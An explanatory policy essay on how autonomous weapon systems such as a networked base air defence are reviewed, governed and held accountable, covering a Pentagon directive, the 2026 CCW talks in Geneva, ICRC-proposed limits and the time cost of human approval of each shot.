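CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should count the coordinating software as a weapon system in its own right. It proposes covering any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human action, whether that agent is in a munition or in the software that commands one. This would close the gap in the example. But the paper also proposes extending the directive to every agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include the program that filters engine noise from the microphones. Reviewers might then have too many agents to examine any of them well.

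The group seems the most workable unit to review, if it includes every component that can change whether a launcher fires or at which target. The group's review would cover the noise filter, which would not need a separate review by three senior officials. The group's boundary is still hard to draw when a base uses a track from a ship or an ally. Just Security expects networks of connected platforms to put pressure on any policy that focuses on the weapon system.

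Allies also work to different standards. According to The Cove, the United Kingdom requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires appropriate judgment and care with clear human responsibility, while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in 2025. If one ally's radar identifies a target and another's launcher fires at it, each ally may have properly reviewed its own system without either having reviewed the two working together.

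### When a platform or an update joins

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the earlier approval. The directive does not define how large a difference is substantial. But it compares the changed weapon with the version officials approved rather than the previous version, so ten small updates should count together. When several manufacturers update different drones, somebody has to keep track of the combined changes.

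After a weapon's first operational test, testers must check that its critical safety features still work whenever it is changed. They also look for new "operating states", the directive's term for combinations of conditions the system can be in, and may have to retest the whole system if a change affects how it moves from one state to another. This is manageable for a single drone, but each platform that joins a group multiplies the combinations. The directive also calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but it doesn't prescribe a method, and engineers have no general one.

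An update can also change whether the system is lawful, even if the launcher stays the same. If new software lets the camera drone label pickup trucks as well as aircraft, and the launcher accepts its labels, the base can fire at a kind of target that no lawyer considered. Reviewers could approve some changes in advance, such as replacing a drone with an identical one, and treat anything that adds a target type or a path to the launcher as a new weapon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments. That should spare each base from reassessing the same parts, but it can't replace a test of how the parts work together.

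### Who is responsible for a wrong shot?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever of its machines made the error. Individual guilt is harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so firing at an airliner by honest mistake usually isn't one. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but that rule doesn't cover a launcher's errors, because a machine can't commit a crime.

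Spreading the decision makes it more likely that everyone involved acted reasonably. The engineer trained the classifier on the available data, an officer set the confidence threshold by the manual, and the operator switched on a system that had passed its tests. The Tornado inquiry reached a similar conclusion about a single battery, finding that the crew had followed their rules and that the criteria were flawed.

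The situation can also change between a commander's approval and the attack. Just Security gives the example of a commander who approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one, and whether the commander would be responsible if it then attacked something unlawfully.

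A force can prevent part of this by naming, before anyone switches the group on, one commander responsible for everything the group does. Investigators would also need the records that the Senate draft requires. Those records would have to come from every platform and be timed by matching clocks, because the launcher's own log would show only that it received a target and fired.

### The UN talks

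States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2025 the working text of the CCW's expert group described an autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components. Under that wording, the base's microphones, software and launcher could count as one system.

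The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group has two more years to draft an "instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened during the last night. A proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", but by 3:30 that phrase had gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome.

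Russia says that existing law already governs these weapons, and it rejected the word "negotiate". The United States prefers voluntary norms. Løvold blames both for weakening the text, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as blocking formal negotiations.

**China** has supported a ban in principle, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. Its 2018 paper for the talks defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. That definition would exclude a base defence with an off switch, along with nearly every system an armed force would want to buy.

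Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the states that wanted a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says they wanted to finish negotiating it within a year. According to JURIST, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Not all of these states want to ban every autonomous weapon.

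The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has since 2021 proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or have effects users can't adequately predict, and restricting the rest. After the conference, it repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against another. These resolutions show how large the majority is, but they are not binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a message to the Geneva conference, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). The supporters could now negotiate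 a treaty outside the CCW, as other states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties.

### Four limits applied to the base

The ICRC would limit the types of target the remaining weapons may attack, and the area, duration and scale of their use, including the number of engagements. The CCW's expert group listed similar measures in its 2023 report. None of these measures would prohibit the example base from defending itself automatically.

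| Limit | Possible rule at the base | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only missiles and uncrewed aircraft | Automatic fire at people and crewed aircraft | Software labels a jet as a missile |
| Area | Only within 15 km, never over the village | Shots near homes and airliners' routes | Position errors, or too little time left to fire |
| Duration | Permission ends after 30 minutes | Firing under orders from a raid that is over | Operators renew it out of habit |
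| Number | A person must renew permission after six shots | A long run of wrong shots | Launchers lose the shared count when radios fail |

Limits on target type are the most attractive in law because they directly address distinction, but they depend on software that may be wrong. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would have complied with such a limit, since its display showed a missile. The other limits are easier to verify because they don't require the system to recognize the target. But they can't make an individual shot lawful, because a system could stay within the permitted area, half hour and six shots and still hit a passing airliner.

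Each limit also takes away some protection. A cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour crosses the last 15 kilometres in one minute, so that area rule would remove most of the base's three and a half minutes. A 30-minute limit means 48 renewals a day if the base needs constant cover. The base could instead use a wide area and long duration for surveillance and switch on the launchers only during a raid.

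### Is approving each shot too slow?

The main military objection to stricter human control is that an attacker can send more targets than people can approve. *Defining Autonomy* says that operators won't be able to keep up with the volume of data or the pace of decisions. The directive accepts much of this argument in its exemption for massed and sudden attacks.

How strong it is depends on the threat's speed. If an operator needs 15 seconds to check each target, as assumed earlier, cruise missiles that cross the radar horizon together leave time for at most 14 approvals, even with no time allowed for the interceptors to fly. Drones flying at 180 kilometres an hour and the same height take about 17 minutes to cover the same distance. Approving 84 of them, the number in the Ukrainian attack that NSATU cites, would take one operator 21 minutes, which is too long, but two operators could do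 it in ten and a half.

Instead of approving every shot or none, an operator can approve a particular flight of drones as one target group. With a limit of six shots per approval, 84 drones would take 14 approvals, or three and a half minutes, if every shot hit. If each shot had a 0.7 chance of hitting and the launchers fired again after a miss, they would need about 120 shots and 20 approvals, which would take five minutes.

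Approving targets as a group works best when everything in the group looks and moves alike. A friendly jet flying home among enemy drones could be approved for attack along with them. Approving each target separately takes longer, but against slow drones a force can often reduce the delay by paying for more operators. No realistic number of operators would have time to examine each missile in a fast salvo, so the human decision has to come earlier, when a commander sets the limits and decides to switch the launchers on.
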